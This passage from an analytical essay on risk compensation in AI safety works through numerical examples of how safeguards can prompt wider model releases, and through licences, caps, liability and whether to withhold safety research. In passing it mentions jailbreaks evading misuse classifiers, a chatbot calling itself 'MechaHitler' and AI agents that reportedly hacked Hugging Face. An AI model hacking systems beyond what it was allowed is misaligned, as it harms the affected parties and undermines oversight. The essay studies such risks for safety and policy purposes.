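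- they had already changed their behaviour because of the danger;
- its direct effect is large;
- it prevents accidents instead of making them less severe;
- an accident would do little material damage.

For AI, an especially useful clue to the offset is whether developers have already changed their behaviour because of the risk that the advance reduces. Drivers who slow down on a narrow road speed up once it is wider. Likewise, a developer that has restricted a model because of its hacking ability will probably expand access after improving its safeguards against hacking, but a better fraud filter may change nothing, since fraud was not the reason for the restriction.

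The offset can be large when people notice a change immediately. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports an experiment in which a more powerful engine gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety when crossing in front of an oncoming car. Drivers used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps, an offset of 74%. For driving and household electricity, Gillingham and colleagues find that people typically take back 5% to 40% of an energy saving through extra use, but caution against applying such figures elsewhere because the response to petrol prices differs even between Californian counties.

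The differences between the comparison and the case in question then push the estimate up or down:

| What to check | Larger offset | Smaller offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | The developer is holding back for safety's sake | It is already going as far as it can |
| Rivalry | Rivals get the same advance and have room to expand | Rivals have already pushed one another to the performance boundary |
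| Who bears the loss | Mostly the public | Mostly the developer |
| Visibility | Decision-makers notice the advance or overrate it | They don't notice it or they underrate it |
| Time lag | The estimate covers several years | It covers only the first months |
| What the advance protects | It opens the way to more dangerous systems | It protects systems already in wide use |

These adjustments overlap, so an estimator shouldn't just add them up. A developer that ignores harm to the public may have no restraint left to give up, in which case the first row outweighs the third. The third row matters most for a system the developer hasn't released yet, because the dangerous valley occurs there.

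The offset also depends on whether anyone can reverse the response. Suppose a safeguard stops working at the start of a year and the developer notices after a month. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it, so people are exposed for one month instead of twelve. But no one can recall copies that people have downloaded.

### A safeguard on a model already in use

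Suppose a developer adds a safeguard to a model that anyone can already use. The safeguard removes 90% of the harm per use, and use grows by 30% as a result. Compared with its old level, risk is

1.3 × 0.1 = 0.13

This is a fall of 87% instead of 90%, so the offset ratio is (0.3 × 0.1)/0.9, or about 3%.

These inputs are uncertain. The offset would be 25% if the safeguard removed 80% of the harm and use doubled, but 0.5% if it removed 95% and use grew by 10%. The safeguard is clearly worth having in both cases, so there is little reason to spend months refining the estimate. Use would have to grow tenfold to cancel a 90% reduction in harm, which is unlikely for a model that is already public.

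### A safeguard that permits a release

Now suppose a developer has limited a model to a few organisations because it is dangerous. A new safeguard removes 99% of the harm per use, and the developer responds by releasing the model to everyone, which multiplies exposure by 1,000. Risk is now

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

times its old level. The offset ratio is (999 × 0.01)/0.99, or about 1,009%. This safeguard lets through only a tenth as much harm per use as the one in the first example, but its effect on total risk looks far worse.

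The numbers are invented, but Anthropic made the same kind of move when it released Fable 5.

The tenfold rise assumes that the model would otherwise have stayed restricted. But the developer might have released it anyway, perhaps because it needed the money. If q is the chance of an equally wide release without the safeguard, expected risk without the safeguard is

1,000q + (1 − q) = 1 + 999q

This equals 10 when q is 9/999, or about 0.9%. If the chance is higher than that, the safeguard lowers expected risk.

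| Chance of an equally wide release without the safeguard | Expected risk without it | Risk with it | Effect of the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 10 | Ten times the risk |
| 0.9% | 10 | 10 | None |
| 5% | 51 | 10 | 80% lower |
| 20% | 201 | 10 | 95% lower |

The break-even chance doesn't depend much on how far exposure grows, and it is never higher than the share of harm that the safeguard lets through. If the release multiplied exposure by 10,000, risk with the safeguard would be 100 times its old level, but the break-even chance would still be just under 1%. For this kind of advance, an estimator should therefore put the most effort into estimating f and q.

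The same reasoning applies to a release that comes early. A little over three days of unprotected general access would add as much risk as the protected release adds in a year. If the safeguard prevents even one week of unprotected access, it lowers the risk for that year.

Only an unprotected release that the safeguard prevents or replaces should count towards q. If a rival is going to publish an equally dangerous model anyway, that danger exists with or without the safeguard, so it cancels out of the comparison. But attackers will prefer the rival's model, which may reduce the harm that the protected release adds.

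A low q reflects well on the developer but makes the safeguard look worse. If a company would certainly have kept waiting, a safeguard that persuades it to release the model raises the risk. If the company was about to release the model anyway, the same safeguard prevents a much worse release. Hindsight can also mislead. With a 5% chance of an unprotected release, the safeguard was a good bet, but 19 times out of 20 the model would have stayed restricted without it, so the safeguard increased the risk.

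### How such estimates go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count all growth in use as compensation. Suppose use of a model triples in the year after a safeguard is introduced, but lower prices and better abilities would have doubled it anyway. Then g is 1.5, not 3. If the safeguard removes 80% of the harm per use, the offset is 12.5%, whereas counting all the growth would give 50%.

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports that over five years, vehicles hit 177 pedestrians on 400 painted crossings and 31 on 400 unpainted ones. The painted crossings had nearly six times as many pedestrians hit, but the danger per pedestrian was only about twice as high because more people used them. If officials had chosen to paint the busiest crossings, many of those people were already using them before they were painted.

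Forecasting too high a value of f can also make it look as if people compensated. If engineers expect a safeguard to remove 90% of the harm and it really removes 80%, the shortfall looks like an offset of 11% even if nobody changed their behaviour. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn argue that flawed methods have inflated estimates of how well stability control works in cars. Anyone who used those estimates as a forecast could wrongly conclude that drivers had compensated.

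Other estimates leave out the benefits of extra use. Gillingham and colleagues note that people who run an efficient air conditioner more often enjoy cooler homes. They argue that the extra use is a net loss only if it harms others enough to outweigh that benefit, and that policies to suppress it are likely to do more harm than good. This argument works better for ordinary uses of AI than for catastrophic misuse.

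Some extra use directly reduces harm. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, note that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release. They model a contest in which defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a repair, while attackers need only a working attack. Giving both sides a stronger model at once doesn't help the defenders and can hurt them, but giving it to the defenders first helps them.

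In Landolt and colleagues' model, an attack does less damage as more people install the repair. If 10% of users install it each week, an attack five weeks later does half as much damage as one on the first day. An estimator should therefore ask who gets access first as well as how many people get it. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Landolt and colleagues took their figures for each side's abilities from a panel of language models.

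Total expected harm can fall while the risk of catastrophe rises. Suppose 90% of the expected harm from a model comes from common fraud and 10% from a rare disaster. A safeguard removes 95% of the harm from fraud but only 20% of the disaster risk, and use of the model triples. Total expected harm falls by 62.5%, but the disaster becomes 2.4 times as likely. An estimator should therefore calculate the changes in fraud and disaster risk separately.

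A few years without a disaster are weak evidence that the risk hasn't risen. If the annual chance of a disaster rises from 1% to 3%, the chance of three years without one falls only from 97% to 91%.

The last common mistake is to measure too soon. Gillingham and colleagues explain that when petrol gets cheaper, people can soon take more trips, but they take longer to change cars and longer still to move house. Suppose use of a newly protected model has grown by 10% after three months and has tripled after two years. Meanwhile, attackers learn to evade the safeguard, and f falls from 90% to 70%. Risk rises from 11% of its original level to 90%. If use had stayed at its original level, risk would have reached 30%, so both the extra use and the weaker safeguard contribute to the rise.

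Waiting two years makes the offset harder to isolate, because prices, rivals and models change in the meantime. Gillingham and colleagues trust short- and medium-run estimates more than long-run ones for a similar reason. The best compromise is probably to measure the early response and then repeat the calculation at dates fixed in advance.

### What developers could publish

Developers have most of the missing data. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5's classifiers are triggered combines harmful and harmless requests and leaves out any misuse the classifiers missed. It also doesn't show whether total use has grown. Monthly counts of successful misuse would be more useful if a developer also reported total use and attempted misuse for each form of access, starting before it introduces a safeguard. If the amount of use is a trade secret, the developer could set the first month's figure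 to 100 and report later months relative to it.

Known successes understate the total, but a developer can estimate the rest. Suppose its staff secretly send 1,000 harmful requests that get past the safeguard, and its monitors later find 800 of them. If the monitors also find 400 real cases, the true number is probably about 500. It could be higher, since real attackers may hide better than staff do.

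It would also help to know how serious each success was. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. The first two criteria mostly concern how much harm a success could do, and the last two concern how soon and how often attackers could succeed.

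To measure how customers respond, a developer could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its business customers a month before the rest. If the first group then used the model more than the rest, the safeguard would be the likely reason. To learn how the developer itself responds, outsiders also need the plans it recorded before testing the safeguard and a dated list of any other precautions it later dropped.

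## Choosing and releasing safety work so that its benefit lasts

Trammell ends his analysis of risk compensation with advice for people who do or fund safety research. He assumes their only goal is to avoid a catastrophe, so he gives no weight to the benefits of wider AI use.

### Which work to support

He recommends safety work that developers can't respond to quickly. Suppose a model causes 100 serious incidents a month. A safeguard halves this number, but the developer later expands access until it is back at 100. By then, the safeguard has prevented 1,200 incidents if the expansion comes after two years, but only 50 if it comes after a month. Even if the developer overshoots after two years and the number settles at 120, the extra 20 incidents a month take another five years to cancel out the 1,200 prevented.

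A developer can widen access to a finished model within weeks, but it will likely take much longer to respond if its only options are to build a data centre or train a new model.

Trammell also prefers work that protects systems that will be released anyway over work that makes riskier systems safe enough to release. A better fraud filter for a public chatbot fits this advice, but a method for containing a model that its developer has kept restricted doesn't, because the developer may respond by releasing the model.

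Trammell would also consider k, the value that a developer places on life without the system. In his model with S = 4 and no limit on capability, the offset ratio for further safety work is 133% if k is 1 and 200% if k is 2. He suggests that Americans, being richer, may value life without AI more than people in China do. If so, making American-style systems safer would bring more compensation. This is hard to act on, since nobody has measured k and most techniques soon spread between countries.

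There are still good reasons to work on the riskier systems. Trammell acknowledges that developers already want to fix the products they are about to sell, so outside work on those products may replace work the developers would have done themselves. Guest and colleagues similarly advise governments and charities to fund work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much more useful it makes AI. Their examples include discouraging models from seeking power, detecting unusual behaviour, and creating misaligned models to study how they fail.

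Preparation also takes time. In the model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, so research finished early helps at each new level of capability.

The choice depends mostly on what the developer would do without the work. Developers show little restraint in how fast they train stronger models, so preparing for those models is worthwhile because they will probably arrive whether or not anyone has prepared. Trammell's advice applies better to dangerous abilities that developers do restrict.

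Guest and colleagues want funders to ask how much each project would reduce accidents and misuse, how it might increase them, and whether anyone could prevent the increase. Applicants would answer in detail, and outside experts would look for flaws in their answers.

### How much credit to claim

Trammell's most awkward suggestion is to prefer work that reduces risk more than people think. In his model with S = 4 and k = 1, the chance of survival is 47% if the developer knows the true amount of safety work, S. If it thinks the amount is only half that, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival rises to 78%.

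Researchers can honestly choose to work on something that people underrate, but deliberately understating a result is dishonest. It can also backfire, because developers won't use a technique unless they know about it and think it worthwhile. Suppose a filter for a public model removes 90% of the harm per use. If its inventors report this accurately, there is an 80% chance that the developer adopts it, and use then grows by 30%. If they understate the benefit, the chance of adoption falls to 50%, but use doesn't grow. Expected harm is about 30% of its old level with the accurate report and 55% with the understated one.

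Developers could also test the filter themselves and find that its inventors had understated how well it works. They would then have less reason to believe the inventors' warnings. A regulator that believed the understatement might not require a safeguard that works.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by plainly stating a technique's limits. Guest and colleagues want them to specify which hazards they have addressed and whether the technique should still work on more capable systems. The inventors of a filter might report that it stops 95% of single harmful requests, but that someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. They could add that they have tested it only on current models. This would give developers a reason to adopt the filter without making them overconfident in it. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly argues that regulation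 should make companies that use AI better at noticing risks and acting on them.

Developers have less incentive than independent researchers to be this frank about their own safeguards. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest that governments commission outside experts to check safety claims and publish the results. They add that these experts should praise good work even when they have other worries about the developer.

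Accurate reporting can't stop a well-informed developer, like the one in Trammell's basic model, from taking more risk. Preventing this requires limits on what developers do.

### Conditions, reviews and staged release

A developer can decide what a safeguard must achieve before finding out whether it does. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy points out that such commitments suit people with very different expectations about AI, because they require action only if a model reaches a certain threshold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one possible test for such a threshold, which measures how much a model helps novices simulate key steps in a biological attack by comparing those who use it with those who don't.

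These conditions make it harder for a developer to lower the standard after a disappointing result or a rival's launch. But the developer can still rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied commitment to pause.

The conditions also depend on accurate tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that developers justify releases partly by showing that the risk is below some upper limit. If a model can't do the easy parts of a dangerous task, it almost certainly can't do the whole task. This argument no longer works once a model passes every available test, even if the model isn't dangerous. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems, though such tests may reveal little about a specific danger such as biological weapons.

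A condition can also fail to account for exposure, which here means the number of harmful requests. Suppose a developer promises that no more than 1% of harmful requests will succeed. Up to 100 could then succeed in a month with 10,000 such requests, and up to 500 in a month with 50,000. If the promise were instead no more than 100 successes a month, the developer would have to cut the success rate to 0.2% before allowing harmful requests to grow to 50,000. A promise about total harm limits risk compensation directly, but it is harder to check because some successes go unnoticed.

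Outside reviewers can correct a developer's overconfidence and notice when it drops other precautions. METR has assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and investigated the behaviour of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. But a review does little good if the developer withholds evidence or can ignore the findings. The House draft would at least make audits compulsory, but House Democrats rejected the bill within hours of its release, according to Tech Times.

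Staged release keeps exposure low while the developer learns how well a safeguard works, but it reveals common problems more reliably than rare ones. If 10,000 people use a model without a serious incident, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three in 10,000, which could still mean about 300 incidents among a million users. Attackers may also wait for the general release, so an uneventful early stage can create false confidence.

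If a safeguard fails after release, a developer can limit the damage by withdrawing the model. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping models on the developer's own servers for this reason. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports on a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

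Being able to withdraw a model can lead to more risk-taking. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents whose actions are easy to undo. Their developers may relax the checks on whether an action matches what the user wanted, because the checks annoy users and the mistakes harm people other than the developers. The paper proposes keeping a record for each agent of every failure it causes that someone has to undo, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses.

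The same could apply to whole models. A developer that learns to withdraw a faulty model in one week instead of ten loses the entire benefit if it then releases ten times as many faulty models. Withdrawal also comes too late for harm that is immediate and irreversible.

### Licences, caps and liability

A licensing authority can keep a system out of the dangerous valley by refusing its release. Guest and colleagues think a government may judge a release better than the developer because the government gains less from it. The Senate draft that Stan describes includes a power to block unsafe models, which could serve the same purpose. Licensing fails if the authority overvalues the benefits to its own country or relies on weak evidence from the developer. It can also fail if the authority approves a safeguard and ignores the growth in use that follows. To prevent this, a licence could cap use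 and require new approval to exceed the cap.

Caps on capability work even more directly. Trammell suggests combining safety research with a limit on C, the developer's choice of capability and deployment. In his model with k = 1, a cap at the level that the developer would choose when S = 2 has this effect:

| Safety work S | Survival without a cap | Survival with C capped at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
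| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 41% | 90% |

With the cap, society keeps the whole benefit of further safety work. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that technical research may not be enough without decisions about how to deploy and govern it.

Real capability is harder to cap than the variable C. A limit on computing power constrains capability less as developers learn to do more with each chip. Guest and colleagues suggest restricting access to very large computing clusters, but warn that this could concentrate power. A cap in one country may also shift development to another.

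Slower development also prolongs the state hazard from having models of a given capability in the world, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes. Suppose a cap extends the time before developers move to the next level from 12 months to 24. The total state hazard at the present level rises unless extra safety research cuts the average monthly danger by at least half. The step hazard from training the next model doesn't grow with the delay, and it falls if researchers use the time well.

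*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace models twice as quickly, researchers can use each one for safety work for only half as long. It argues that developers have to hold back whenever capabilities threaten to exceed what existing safety methods can handle. On this view, a cap on capabilities complements safety research by giving it time to catch up.

Liability and compulsory insurance make a developer bear more of the losses it causes, though a developer can't pay more than it owns, and insurance may weaken precautions that the insurer can't see. If the insurer charges a flat annual premium, the developer's premium doesn't rise with extra use. Suppose the insurer instead charges one cent per session, equal to the expected damage, and a safeguard lowers both the damage and the premium to 0.2 cents. The developer may still increase use fivefold and pay as much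 as before, but it has a reason to do so only if the extra sessions are worth more than the damage they risk. Charging per session works for accidents that insurers can estimate and pay for, which excludes the worst catastrophes.

### Whether to withhold safety research

If these limits are missing, a researcher might wonder whether to withhold a safety technique, or not develop it at all. Wei Dai (2025) makes the best case for holding back in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system with obvious unsolved safety problems, but they may allow it if the problems are obscure. Solving an obvious problem can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that working on obvious problems may do more harm than good, and that making an obscure problem obvious is almost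 as good as solving it.

Suppose a model has an obvious fault with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and an obscure one with a 30% chance. Two more years of research would reduce the obscure risk to 20%. If researchers publish a fix for the obvious fault now, the developer releases the model now, and the risk is 30%. If they withhold the fix, the developer may wait two years, by which time someone else has found a fix, and the risk is 20%. But the developer may instead release the model now with both faults, at a risk of 44%. Withholding the fix lowers expected risk only if the chance that the developer releases the model with both faults is below about 42%.

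Several commenters on the essay doubted that developers would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". In reply to a similar objection, Dai said the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay releases. Hacking safeguards seem to be one of them, judging by Fable 5 and Astra.

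Solving an obvious problem can also help with obscure ones. Christiano defended his work on human feedback partly by arguing that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can study harder problems. A second argument is that someone else might have developed the technique soon afterwards, in which case withholding it would have gained little time. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this argument and says that advancing capabilities does more harm than it appears to. Many short delays could add up, but only if most of the researchers involved cooperated.

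Another reason to withhold alignment research, unrelated to risk compensation, is that techniques for making a model do what its developer intends also help malicious developers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this danger as an empirical question and recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of it. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use alignment methods but argues against stopping the research, because badly aligned models already harm people.

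Withholding a safety technique has drawbacks too. Other researchers can't check or improve a technique they don't know about. In medicine, delaying PrEP led to avoidable HIV infections. Arguments like Dai's may also discourage useful work. One reader of his essay came to care slightly less about preventing AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Publishing evidence that a model is dangerous may also prompt rivals to speed up, because they learn from it that someone has built a powerful model. OpenAI has reported starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish a warning and a rival that may speed up in response. Suppose a warning lets other people fix their software, which cuts the risk of an accident by four percentage points, but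 a rival that speeds up adds six points. If half of all warnings make the rival speed up, each warning still lowers the risk by one point on average.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce expected risk if the developer's only reward for publishing them is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The developer would then have no reason to publish a warning that increased this chance. If it has other rewards, the reduction is no longer guaranteed. Over some range, doubling the developer's gain from publishing doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that the rival responds to each. In the example, every warning would then make the rival speed up and raise the risk by two points. Publicity could be such a reward, and OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing".

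Sharing findings with a limited group is often better than silence. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce how often a public warning makes the rival speed up. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who build safeguards, if the findings would also help others make models more capable. They think this restriction will often be inappropriate because it limits scrutiny.

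Not publishing is also easier to reverse than not doing the work. A researcher with a finished fix can hand it over if a developer is about to release a model without one. But a developer that knows about the fix may press ahead because it expects to get it. The fix may also be untested on that developer's model.

Withholding a technique to prevent compensation makes sense only if all of these conditions hold:

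- The problem it solves is really delaying a release or a training run.
- The system would still be dangerous enough after the fix that going ahead would do more harm than good.
- People would use the extra time to reduce the remaining danger.
- Nobody else is likely to publish the technique soon.
- Limited sharing, or a cap on how developers use the technique, would not work as well.

Few techniques are likely to meet all five. A better filter for a public model does not meet them all, because the model is already in use. The most plausible candidate is a method that would remove the last visible obstacle to releasing a very dangerous system. Its inventor would need good evidence that the developer would wait without it, and outsiders rarely have such evidence.
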